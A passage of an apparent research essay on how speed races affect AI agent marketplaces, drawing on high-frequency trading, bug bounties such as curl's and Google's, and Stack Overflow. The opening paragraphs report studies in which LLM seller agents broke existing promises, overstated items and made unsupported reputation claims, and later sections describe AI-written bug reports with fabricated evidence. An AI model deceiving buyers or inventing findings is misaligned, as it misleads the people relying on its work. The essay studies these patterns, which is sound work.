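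Many of these promises look careless. Sellers could see their existing agreements, but no label marked an item as already promised. Under ordinary instructions, agents considered the conflict in their recorded reasoning in 24 of the 71 cases and did not mention it in 32. The other 15 cases had no recorded reasoning. An agent that noticed the conflict and went ahead was at least knowingly risking a buyer's trust, though written reasoning cannot prove what it intended.

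Clearer forms of dishonesty did not consistently increase. Attempts to overstate an item's condition or sell something the agent did not own fell from 43 to 37. Unsupported claims about reputation rose from 26 to 40, but only in three of the five models, and chance could explain a change of that size. The instructions also combined deadlines with sales targets and spending limits, so the results cannot show the effect of deadlines alone. No agent earned a reward for finishing before a rival.

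In the tool tasks in *DecepEval*, incentives such as rankings and rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models. Pressure, which included deadlines, penalties and high stakes, produced the least in seven. If this holds in real races, the chance of winning may lead agents to lie more than time pressure does.

Financial trouble is another form of pressure, but *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear link between falling revenue and misaligned messages among trading agents. The estimate was imprecise, and the odds of such messages from agents with falling revenue could have been anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the odds for other agents.

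An agent may not respond to a deadline unless its instructions keep mentioning it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents often failed to reach a deal in time when they were told the limit only once. Reminding them at every turn to act with urgency produced more deals than giving them a numerical countdown. The comparison didn't measure honesty, but it suggests that a race may affect what agents promise mainly through their operators' instructions to hurry.

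## What speed races do in automated trading

Trading programs have raced one another on stock exchanges for decades, and exchanges log each message with a precise time. These records measure the cost of a race far better than any data yet available from marketplaces for AI agents. In some races, every program already has the right price and only has to act on it first. These races mainly make trading more expensive. In others, a program has to interpret news, and it can trade before it has finished. These races can also make prices wrong.

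Both kinds of race take place in a continuous order book, which is a running list of standing offers to buy and sell. A market maker is a firm that posts offers to do both, such as buying a share at $9.99 and selling it at $10.01. It hopes to earn the difference, called the spread, from investors who want to trade immediately. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

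### Picking off an outdated price

Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.01 when it is worth $10.00, and public news then raises its value to $10.10. The market maker sends a message to withdraw the outdated offer while other trading firms send orders to buy at $10.01. If one of these orders arrives first, the firm that sent it gains 9 cents and the market maker loses 9 cents, which is called latency arbitrage. If ten firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, the market maker withdraws its offer in time only one time in ten.

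Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed how these losses determine the spread. Let h be half the spread, a the rate at which ordinary investors trade, b the rate at which news changes the share's value, and J the size of the change. The spread settles where

a · h = b · E[max(J − h, 0)]

The left side is a market maker's income from investors, and the right side is the total prize for picking off outdated offers. A change smaller than half the spread yields no prize. Each of the N fast firms can either post offers or chase other firms' outdated ones. A firm that chases wins 1/N of the prize. The market maker earns the income from investors but loses (N − 1)/N of the prize, so the two roles pay equally well when that income equals the total prize.

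If nine investors trade each minute and news moves the value by 10 cents once a minute, h is 1 cent, giving the prices $9.99 and $10.01. Investors pay a total of 9 cents a minute. The market maker loses 8.1 cents of this to the other nine firms, leaving each of the ten firms with 0.9 cents. Nobody in the model has private information, so without latency arbitrage, competition would shrink the spread to zero.

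The condition does not depend on how fast the firms are, so investors would still pay 9 cents a minute if every firm became a thousand times faster. But a firm that became even slightly faster than the others would win every race, so all the firms have reason to keep spending on speed. If new firms can enter freely, this spending rises until it uses up the whole prize, and the investors' 9 cents go towards cables, antennas and computer chips.

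In Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, stopping early made the work worse. In a trading race, more time would not improve the result, because the right price is already known. The outdated price disappears whether the market maker withdraws it or a rival trades on it. The race therefore makes trading more expensive for investors but does not make prices less accurate.

Budish and colleagues trace the problem to exchanges processing messages one by one. Even if several firms with identical equipment see the news at the same instant, the exchange must process one firm's message first, and that firm gets the profit. They propose batch auctions, which would treat all orders from a short window as simultaneous.

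Evidence from currency markets supports the link between these losses and the spread. *Toxic Arbitrage* (Foucault, Kozhan and Tham, 2015) studied moments when the exchange rates among three currencies were briefly inconsistent, so that a trader could profit by converting money through all three. Some of these gaps arise because one price is outdated, and they close when somebody trades on that price or the trader who posted it updates it. A 1% increase in the likelihood of a trade closing the gap was associated with a 4% wider spread. This is a correlation, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

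### What the losers' messages reveal

Ordinary market data record trades and standing offers but not the failed attempts of firms that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found these attempts in the London Stock Exchange's message logs. The exchange sends a failure notice when a firm tries to take an offer that has just gone, or to withdraw one that somebody has just accepted. A race appears in the logs as some firms succeeding and others failing at almost the same moment.

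The logs covered 350 large UK companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Among the 100 largest, which make up the FTSE 100, the average company's shares had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's but was processed first because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

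Races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The figure rises to 44% under the broadest definition, which allows a race to last up to three thousandths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winning trade was losing money one second later, so even a race over a supposedly known price involves some guesswork.

Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against outdated offers but had posted only 42% of those offers. Everyone else had posted the rest, so on balance the fastest firms took money from slower ones. An AI agent that needs several seconds to revise a posted price would be in the slower group. In a version of the model with slow market makers, a fast firm trades against their outdated offers every time.

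Aquilina and colleagues found that race profits came to about £5.30 for every £100,000 traded outside races. The average spread, which investors pay to trade, was just over £30 on the same amount. They conclude that ending these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, which assumes that market makers would pass their savings on to investors. They also estimate that the races are worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, but this is based on data from one exchange in 2015.

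### Sending an order before the news arrives

When a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) can decide a race, a firm may start sending an order before it knows whether it wants to trade. Eurex is Europe's biggest derivatives exchange, and its *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the first bytes of a message reserved its place in the network's queue. Traders therefore had a reason to send messages just to hold a place. In 2020 Eurex introduced an address to which traders could redirect messages they no longer wanted, and its network equipment discards whatever arrives there.

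This practice, called speculative triggering, has since led to a legal dispute. The Paris trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that competitors went far beyond Eurex's rules by sending millions of malformed messages, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex maintained that the practice complied with its rules. Global Trading reported that by February 2026, the New York and Hong Kong exchanges and the exchange operator Cboe had clarified that they ban speculative triggering with malformed messages. US regulators suspended Cboe's rule in March 2026.

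Agents could do something similar in a marketplace that gives each task to the first agent to claim it. An agent could claim every task as soon as it was posted, then read the descriptions and release the tasks it didn't want. It would win more of the tasks it wanted, but other agents could not start on the rest until it released them. A fee for releasing a task would discourage this.

### Trading before checking

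Much like the agents repairing the online shop's checkout, a program that trades on news can act on what it has or take time to check. Dugast and Foucault (2014) modelled this choice in *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*. A trader who acts immediately may be trading on false news, while one who checks first may find that the price has already moved. In the model, more traders act immediately when news is more reliable or when fast technology is cheaper. Cheaper technology makes prices reflect information better, but it also causes more "mini-flash crashes", large price movements that quickly reverse.

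At 1:07 p.m. in New York on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to post "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cited a Reuters estimate that the fall temporarily removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. The AP and the White House denied the report within minutes, and prices recovered.

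The $136.5 billion figure overstates the damage, because most shareholders did not trade and their shares soon regained their value. The people who sold at the low prices took the real losses, and those who bought from them made matching gains.

Trading programs probably contributed to the fall in stock prices. News companies were already selling articles in a form that such programs could read, as Fortune's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) explained. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* attributed most of the selling to computers and quoted a critic of high-speed trading who doubted that people would have reacted the same way. But people also read the tweet, and the fall lasted minutes, which gave them enough time to sell.

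DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire. A program that made a simple check of the wire before selling could have found reason to doubt the message, although a real report might also have taken some time to appear there.

Selling without checking may still have made sense for an individual trader. Suppose a trader who sells immediately gains 4% if the report is true and loses 1% if it is false. Selling is then profitable on average if the report is more than 20% likely to be true, and Associated Press reports are normally true far more often than that. In Dugast and Foucault's model, a reliable source attracts more traders who act before checking, so its rare errors can move prices further.

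### When quick signals replace careful ones

The false tweet did no lasting harm to prices because the truth came out quickly and at no cost to traders. But careful research usually costs money, and fast trading can make it less profitable. Dugast and Foucault (2017) modelled this effect in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, a heavily revised version of the earlier paper.

An asset will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so its price starts at $0.50. Some traders buy a quick signal about its value. With probability θ the signal is genuine and reveals the value, and otherwise it is pure noise. Other traders buy a checked signal, which arrives one period later and also reveals whether the quick one was genuine. Some traders may buy both.

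If θ is 0.75 and enough traders act on a favourable quick signal, the price rises to $0.875. What a careful trader can earn afterwards depends on whether this has happened:

- If the price is still $0.50, the careful trader makes $0.50 when the signal is genuine, which is three quarters of the time. The average profit is $0.375.
- If the price is already $0.875, a genuine signal yields only $0.125. If the signal was noise, the asset is worth $0.50 on average, so the trader gains $0.375 by selling. The average profit is $0.1875.

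The fast traders have halved the reward for checking. More generally, the careful trader's average profit is θ/2 if the price has not moved and θ(1 − θ) if it has. These amounts apply when there are few careful traders, because more of them would compete the profit away.

Fast trading can also make checking more profitable. If θ is 0.25, the careful trader earns $0.125 when the price has not moved and $0.1875 when it has, because there are then more mistakes to correct. After accounting for how many traders buy each signal, Dugast and Foucault find that this can happen only if θ is below about 0.29. Above that level, a cheaper quick signal always reduces demand for the checked one. At a θ of 0.29, the quick signal points the right way about 65% of the time, because even noise is right half the time.

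The table below applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which θ is 0.75 and the checked signal costs $0.06 to produce. It gives the number of traders buying each signal as a multiple of the number of ordinary investors. The error is the average squared difference between the price and the asset's final value. It would be 0.25 if nobody traded on information.

| Cost of quick signal | Buyers of quick signal | Buyers of checked signal | Early price error | Later price error |
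|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| $0.07 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| $0.05 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| $0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

As the quick signal gets cheaper, early prices become more accurate, but later prices at first become less accurate. When the quick signal costs about $0.06, demand for the checked signal collapses because careful traders can no longer earn back the cost of producing it. Even if the quick signal is free, the error in later prices is about 31% higher than when nobody bought it.

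The collapse depends on the fixed cost of producing a checked signal. If checking cost very little, as with looking at a news wire, some traders would still buy the checked signal. The later price would still become less accurate, but only slightly.

Companies still find ways to sell faster access to information. In July 2026, Techdirt's *High frequency trading* reported that Trump Media planned to sell a feed that would deliver posts from Truth Social's ten most influential accounts, including President Trump's, faster than ordinary notifications. Buyers would get the posts sooner but still have to work out what they meant.

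The market in this model rewards careful work more than the shop did. A trader can profit by correcting the price after others have acted on noise, whereas the shop's second agent earned nothing for its correction. In marketplaces for agents, fast work may therefore discourage careful work even when the fast answers are often wrong.

### Evidence on careful research

If fast trading discourages research, share prices should contain less information about a company's earnings before the company announces them. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested this on 54,879 US stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares over three months. Weller measured how much of a price change came before the announcement. If a share rises by $10 over the month ending with the announcement, and $4 of that comes at the announcement, investors had anticipated 60%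 of the change.

Weller found that each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices by 9% to 13%. The effect extended up to a month before scheduled announcements. This matches the prediction that fast trading reduces careful research, but algorithmic trading covers much more than acting on quick signals. Programs can also detect when a well-informed investor starts buying and buy ahead of them, which would discourage research for a different reason.

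A trial by US regulators, the Tick Size Pilot, helps to rule out the possibility that algorithmic traders simply prefer companies that are harder to research. The regulators increased the smallest allowed price step for randomly chosen shares. Algorithmic trading in those shares fell, and their prices became better predictors of the next quarter's earnings. The larger price step also changed other features of trading, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not fully explain the improvement.

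Bai, Philippon and Savov (2015), cited by Dugast and Foucault, found that over the longer term prices had become less informative across all US shares but more informative for companies in the S&P 500. Large companies attract plenty of algorithmic trading, so other changes must have outweighed any harm it does to research on them.

### Short-run and long-run accuracy

Other studies find that fast traders make prices more accurate. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, examined trading on Nasdaq, a US exchange, and found that high-frequency firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary ones, which moves prices closer to their proper level. Their trades predicted price changes over the next few seconds.

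Fast traders also react sensibly to economic news. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) examined a fund and a futures contract that both track the S&P 500. In the first quarter of a second after an announcement, trading became ten times as intense, and the balance of buying and selling shifted in the direction implied by the news. Programs can read these announcements and easily tell whether a figure is above or below forecasts, so they lose little accuracy by reacting immediately.

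Company earnings are harder to interpret, but prices still react quickly. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that a company's share price almost always jumps after an earnings announcement, and that other companies' prices become more likely to jump. The first price after the announcement could still be too high or too low.

These results are compatible with Weller's because the two measure different kinds of price accuracy. Short-run accuracy means that a price quickly reflects news that is already public. Long-run accuracy means that it comes close to the asset's real value once people have had time to investigate. Fast traders can improve short-run accuracy while reducing the number of people who do the research needed for long-run accuracy, as in the table above. A study that looks only at the seconds after an announcement would detect the improvement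 but not the loss of research.

A requester who hires agents could make the same mistake. If the requester measures how soon an acceptable answer arrives, a race will look like an improvement. The requester may take weeks to discover that agents no longer find the faults that only a slower investigation would reveal.

### Language-model traders

Language models are far too slow for the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured. The best trading agent in the tests by Kang and colleagues took 713 milliseconds to respond, about 100,000 times the typical winning margin in London. A language model could still compete to interpret news that takes people minutes or hours to understand, or it could write a faster program to do the trading.

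Tests of AI trading agents often leave out conditions that matter in a race. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that chose its own trades. Only 47 of those 80 reported trading costs, and the same number specified how the system's orders would be carried out. An agent can look profitable in a simulation that fills every order at the price the agent saw, but lose money if faster traders have already taken that price. The review lists latency among the main obstacles to using these agents.

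*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* offers more direct evidence on how language models weigh waiting against losing a trade. The study recreated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one item per round. Each knew only its own limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. These limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. The best possible outcome was six trades at $2.00, for total gains of $7.50.

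On its turn, an agent could accept the best offer from the other side or improve on the best offer from its own side. Waiting for a better price was risky, because a rival could undercut the agent's offer or the round, which lasted up to 300 turns, could end before it traded. The software chose at random who went next, so responding faster brought no advantage.

Most improvements were only one cent, the smallest used. An agent that improves by a cent keeps almost all of its possible profit, but a rival can easily beat its offer. The models differed in how large a gap between the best buying and selling offers they would accept in order to trade:

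| Model | Gap at which agents usually traded | Average trades per round | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | almost zero | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $0.50 | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | buyers about $0.25, sellers almost zero | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% |

GPT-5.4's agents lost the most by holding out. In their worst round, they achieved 36% of the possible gains, leaving $4.80 of the $7.50 unclaimed. They kept improving their offers one cent at a time until the round ended. Longer rounds might have produced more trades, but traders in a real market also lose money by agreeing slowly.

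Willingness to accept a gap doesn't explain all the differences. Gemini's agents accepted the largest gaps, but GPT-5.4-mini's agents completed more trades and achieved more of the possible gains. Many of GPT-5.4-mini's buyers raised their offers by more than 25 cents at a time, which may have helped them reach agreement sooner.

All three models did worse than people at finding the ideal price. In Smith's experiment with people, the typical gap between trading prices and the ideal price fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. For GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 27.6% to 11.7%. The two larger models showed no steady improvement.

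Gemini was the only model whose written reasoning the researchers could examine. Its agents wrote more about strategy and profit when they improved an offer slightly, and used more words about urgency and certainty, such as "immediate" and "guarantee", when they accepted one. They may therefore have given more weight to completing a trade as the round went on, although written reasoning does not always show what caused a decision.

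Competition did not make these agents rush, and many held out for an extra cent at the risk of ending the round with nothing. The shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market, by contrast, usually took the first proposal. The two markets' rules may explain part of this difference. A shopping agent could finish its task by accepting a proposal, while a trading agent could always try for a better price and got no reward for acting sooner.

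## Open calls for submissions and the cost of checking them

A requester who invites anyone to submit work usually has to pay somebody to read even the losing entries, whereas a stock exchange rejects a losing message automatically, at almost no cost. The best-documented open calls are bug bounties, in which a company or software project rewards outsiders who report faults that attackers could exploit. Usually only the first valid report of each fault earns the reward. According to *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?*, a help page from the security platform Cantina, later reports of the same fault earn nothing.

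### When an open call pays for itself

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model of such a call. Let V be the average value of a valid report to the requester, b the reward for it, and C the cost of checking any report, valid or not. If a share p of the submissions is valid, the requester gains p(V − b) − C on each one, so the call pays for itself only while

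p > C / (V − b)

The figures below are invented to show how the break-even moves.

| Situation | Cost of a check | Value of a valid report | Reward | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 | $2,000 | $500 | 13% |
| No reward | $200 | $2,000 | $0 | 10% |
| Double reward | $200 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 20% |
| Checks take twice as long | $400 | $2,000 | $500 | 27% |

The sender breaks even at a far lower chance of success than the requester. If an AI agent can write and send a report for $1, a $500 reward makes the report worth sending at any chance of success above 0.2%. On a report with a 5% chance, the sender gains $24 on average and the requester loses $125. Between 0.2% and 13%, senders profit on average while the requester loses money.

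Real costs can be at least as lopsided. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides (Stenberg, 2026), includes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time each, reviewing the findings would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as generating them.

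### Free entry, and what the race adds

In the model by Laszka and colleagues, hunters (the people looking for faults) spend no time validating what they find unless the requester has a policy against invalid reports. This happens even though the model contains no race. Validation doesn't change whether a fault is real, and without such a policy hunters lose nothing by sending an invalid report, so they have no reason to hold any back.

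Suppose a hunter has found something with a 20% chance of being a real vulnerability. Checking it would take $80 worth of time, during which a rival, if there is one, has a 10% chance of reporting the same thing. Sending it unchecked earns $100 on average. Checking it first earns an average of $20 without a rival and $10 with one. The hunter earns more by skipping the check in both cases, and when there is a rival, the race accounts for only $10 of the $90 difference.

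The race matters more when rejected reports hurt a hunter's reputation. If each rejection also cost this hunter $110 in reputation, sending the finding unchecked would earn $12. With no rival, the hunter would then check first and earn $20, but a rival would reduce the earnings from checking to $10, so the hunter would still send the finding unchecked.

Requesters had trouble with invalid reports long before language models. Laszka and colleagues report that Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programs invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. The figure at its competitor HackerOne was 54% before that company took measures against invalid reports. Some hunters forwarded the output of automated scanners, which were often wrong. Language models made invalid reports easier to write and harder to dismiss. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers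 reject bounty reports, describes AI-written submissions that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence, which maintainers can spend hours disproving.

A reward that grows over time would give hunters some reason to wait before reporting a fault. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a proposed auction in which the reward rises steadily and goes to the first person who reports the fault. If a $500 reward rose by $10 a day, a hunter would gain from waiting only while the daily chance of losing to a rival was below about 2%. The hunter could use that time to check the finding, but one who had already checked it would also wait, leaving users exposed to a known fault.

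### Duplicates and queues

Hunters who run the same tools on the same code find the same faults. If each run of a tool has an even chance of finding a particular fault, two hunters will find it 75% of the time and send the requester one report on average. Ten hunters will almost certainly find it, but they will send five reports on average. The four extra reports take time to read, and only the first hunter gets paid.

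Duplicates can also make a call for submissions lose money, even when many of the reports are accurate. With the starting figures above, checking 100 reports costs $20,000. If 20 of them describe different vulnerabilities, the requester nets $10,000. If those 20 describe only ten different vulnerabilities, the requester loses $5,000, assuming that a duplicate takes as long to check as any other report.

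Keeping the prize small does not prevent a flood of submissions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56 to the first finder of each error in his books, and most recipients frame the cheque instead of cashing it, according to Futility Closet's *Finders' Fees* (2009). In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth announced that he would not read reports sent after 25 November 2026 until he had published updated lists of known errors. Language models had enabled readers to submit errors faster than he could verify them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. The money can hardly explain the flood. Some readers may have wanted credit for being first, but the main cause was probably that errors had become easy to find, made worse because readers couldn't see what others had already sent.

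Even when most submissions are worth reading, they delay one another, and good reports wait as long as bad ones unless someone can quickly tell them apart. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random checking times, a team that can check ten reports a week finishes each one an average of 1.4 days after it arrives if five arrive each week, and a full week after if nine arrive. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a week, and after six months a new report waits more than five weeks.

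### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its security team had seven members in September 2025, when Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how they worked. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that three or four reports arrived each week and that assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days, usually involving several people. The bounty had attracted almost 600 reports in just over six years.

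Reports then began arriving in bursts. In January 2026 the team received seven within sixteen hours, bringing the total for the year so far to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in bug reporting, notes that the share of reports the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened.

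Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports without removing the reward. The Linux news site LWN reported that a form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped, but not enough.

The curl project ended its bounty at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the prospect of payment created "too strong incentives" to look for faults and even to invent them. The project attributed the problem to the reward, not specifically to the rule that the first report wins, and a bounty that paid every valid report equally would also have attracted invented ones.

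### Better reports and a heavier load

Ending curl's bounty did not reduce the number of reports. The project had also left HackerOne, the platform where people submitted reports, but returned in March without a bounty. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, and some were very detailed duplicates.

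The reports improved, possibly because people hoping for easy money left when the bounty ended, and possibly because the models got better. Better models probably explain much of the change, because developers on more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. They were answering an informal poll, so they may not be typical. Neither explanation isolates the effect of racing, since reporters could still compete for public credit after the bounty ended.

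Stenberg (2026) reported in an October post, *ignore the slop*, that invented reports to curl had been practically absent since spring, and that the maintainers' problem was now the large number of good ones. Reports often include a working reproducer, a script that triggers the fault, which used to be hard for people to write. Maintainers still have to check these scripts. *Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others.

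A higher valid share doesn't guarantee that a call pays for itself, because the rest of the formula can change too. Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take longer to process and that new findings tend to be less serious. If a check in the invented example came to cost $400 and a valid report were worth only $1,000, 40% of reports would have to be valid for the call to break even, even with no reward.

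The formula also assumes that the requester can buy more checking at the same price, but curl depends on a small group of maintainers. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July and caught up on other work, such as reviewing new features. By late October, about ten reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, a weekly letter. The project had also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time because of a steep rise in AI-assisted code contributions of varying quality.

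On October 26 the curl project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the maintainers could not keep up and hoped outsiders would share the work. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, because bug hunters can see what others have already sent. But attackers also learn about these flaws before users have a fix.

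According to the same post, many researchers start at nearly the same time. As soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, they have AI models search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes. In Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, rivals hurry most when they start close together. But curl no longer pays these researchers, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out rewards, so any remaining race is for recognition.

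Reviewers can sometimes pick out an important report quickly, which limits the harm from a long queue. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Reviewers can't rely on the sender's own rating, because senders labelled everything critical during the bounty, according to LWN.

### Forty-five reports without a race

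In November curl received a large batch of reports with no reward and no rival involved. Its maintainers had signed up for a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and on November 5 one email arrived listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
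| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Submissions that take little effort to generate can therefore overload a team even when agents aren't racing to respond.

The share of valid reports in the batch also depends heavily on what the requester counts. Only 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real problem. Among reports from earlier in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs, in addition to those the team confirmed as vulnerabilities. A bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would count all of these bug reports as failures, even though fixing the bugs improves the software.

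### Google still pays, and still gets invalid reports

Google's open-source bug bounty suggests that better models have not solved the problem of invalid submissions everywhere. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), the program offers $100 to $31,337 per report. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, citing a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It plans to announce changes in early 2027.

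Google had already tightened the rules in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some reports contained imaginary accounts of how an attacker could trigger a fault. Others identified real coding mistakes that could do little harm, such as mistakes in code that never runs. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding certain minor faults, but automated submissions kept rising.

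The contrast with curl could mean that money attracts careless reports even when good models are available. It may also be partly a matter of definition, because more than four fifths of curl's reports were not vulnerabilities either, and Google's statement covers only automated submissions. Without counts from Google, nobody can tell how much the two projects differ.

Google also runs its own AI agents on its code. Keverenge reports that one of them, PageBreak, found more than 500 vulnerabilities of a single type in the company's web applications. Google has to check PageBreak's findings itself, so it has good reason to filter out weak ones first, whereas outside hunters leave the checking to Google.

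The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions because it was receiving so many AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. But in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, described a recent rise in higher-quality AI-assisted submissions and warned against dismissing them outright. HackerOne sells help processing such reports, so it has an interest in keeping bounties open.

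Comparing Cantina's bounties with its competitions could help measure how much racing increases invalid reports. The bounties pay only the first valid report of a fault, while in the competitions a finding's score doesn't depend on when it arrives, as long as it meets the deadline. Both are open to hunters with the same AI tools. If hunters submitted more invalid reports to the bounties than to competitions on similar code with similar rewards, the race would be a likely cause.

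### The human precedent on Stack Overflow

Programmers competed to answer first long before AI made answers easy to write. On Stack Overflow, anyone can answer a programming question, readers vote on the answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) cites earlier findings that answers begin to arrive after about 21 minutes and that askers typically accept one within a day. It also cites evidence that pursuing reputation points can lead people to answer without considering quality.

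Readers do much of the checking here, but they don't judge each answer independently. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analysed votes on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Voters were more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it, especially when there were many answers. Askers' choices were also more predictable than voters', which the study attributes to askers relying more on shortcuts such as an answer's position on the page. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2, so acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality.

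Mistakes of this kind can spread. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites research in which acceptance marks, scores and authors' reputations misled users into adopting insecure code.

People wrote these answers by hand, so the ease of generating text automatically can't explain the pattern. The race to answer could explain it, but the first person to answer may also know the subject best. Several answers to a question can earn points, so coming second is less of a disadvantage than in a bug bounty. But an answer posted after the asker has accepted another has to win over voters who already favour the accepted one.

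## Rules that remove the advantage of arriving slightly earlier

Stock exchanges, currency platforms and blockchains have tried several rules that weaken the link between arriving slightly earlier and winning.

| Rule | What enters | What happens | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response window | Offers or finished work, until a deadline | The requester compares everything that arrived in time | The response the requester judges best |
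| Frequent batch auction | Orders to buy and sell, during a short interval | The exchange sets one price for all trades | The traders offering the best prices |
| Fixed delay | Every order | The exchange holds each order for the same time | Still the first to arrive, unless some messages skip the delay |
| Random delay | Orders that arrive close together | The exchange shuffles them | One of them, by chance |
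| Sealed bids | Hidden bids, until a deadline | The platform opens them all at once | The best bid |
| Priority auction | Bids for a place in the queue | The platform sells the places | The highest bidder |

### A batch auction from start to finish

*A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) sets out the rules of a frequent batch auction. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, such as 100 milliseconds. During an interval, traders can submit, change or withdraw orders, and the exchange shows none of this activity. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price. If supply and demand meet, all trades take place at the same price. The exchange then publishes the remaining orders and carries them over to the next interval.

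The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions like this every five seconds until 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in Taiwan dollars. Buyers want 20 shares at up to $10.00 and another 50 at up to $9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at $10.00 and another 50 at $10.01. In the auction, 20 shares trade at $10.00 and 30 remain on offer at that price.

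Under Budish's rules, tied orders from the same interval share the trades in proportion to their size. If two sellers had each offered 25 of the 50 shares at $10.00, each would sell 10. An order left over from an earlier interval goes ahead of new ones at the same price, so a trader can still gain by arriving a whole interval earlier.

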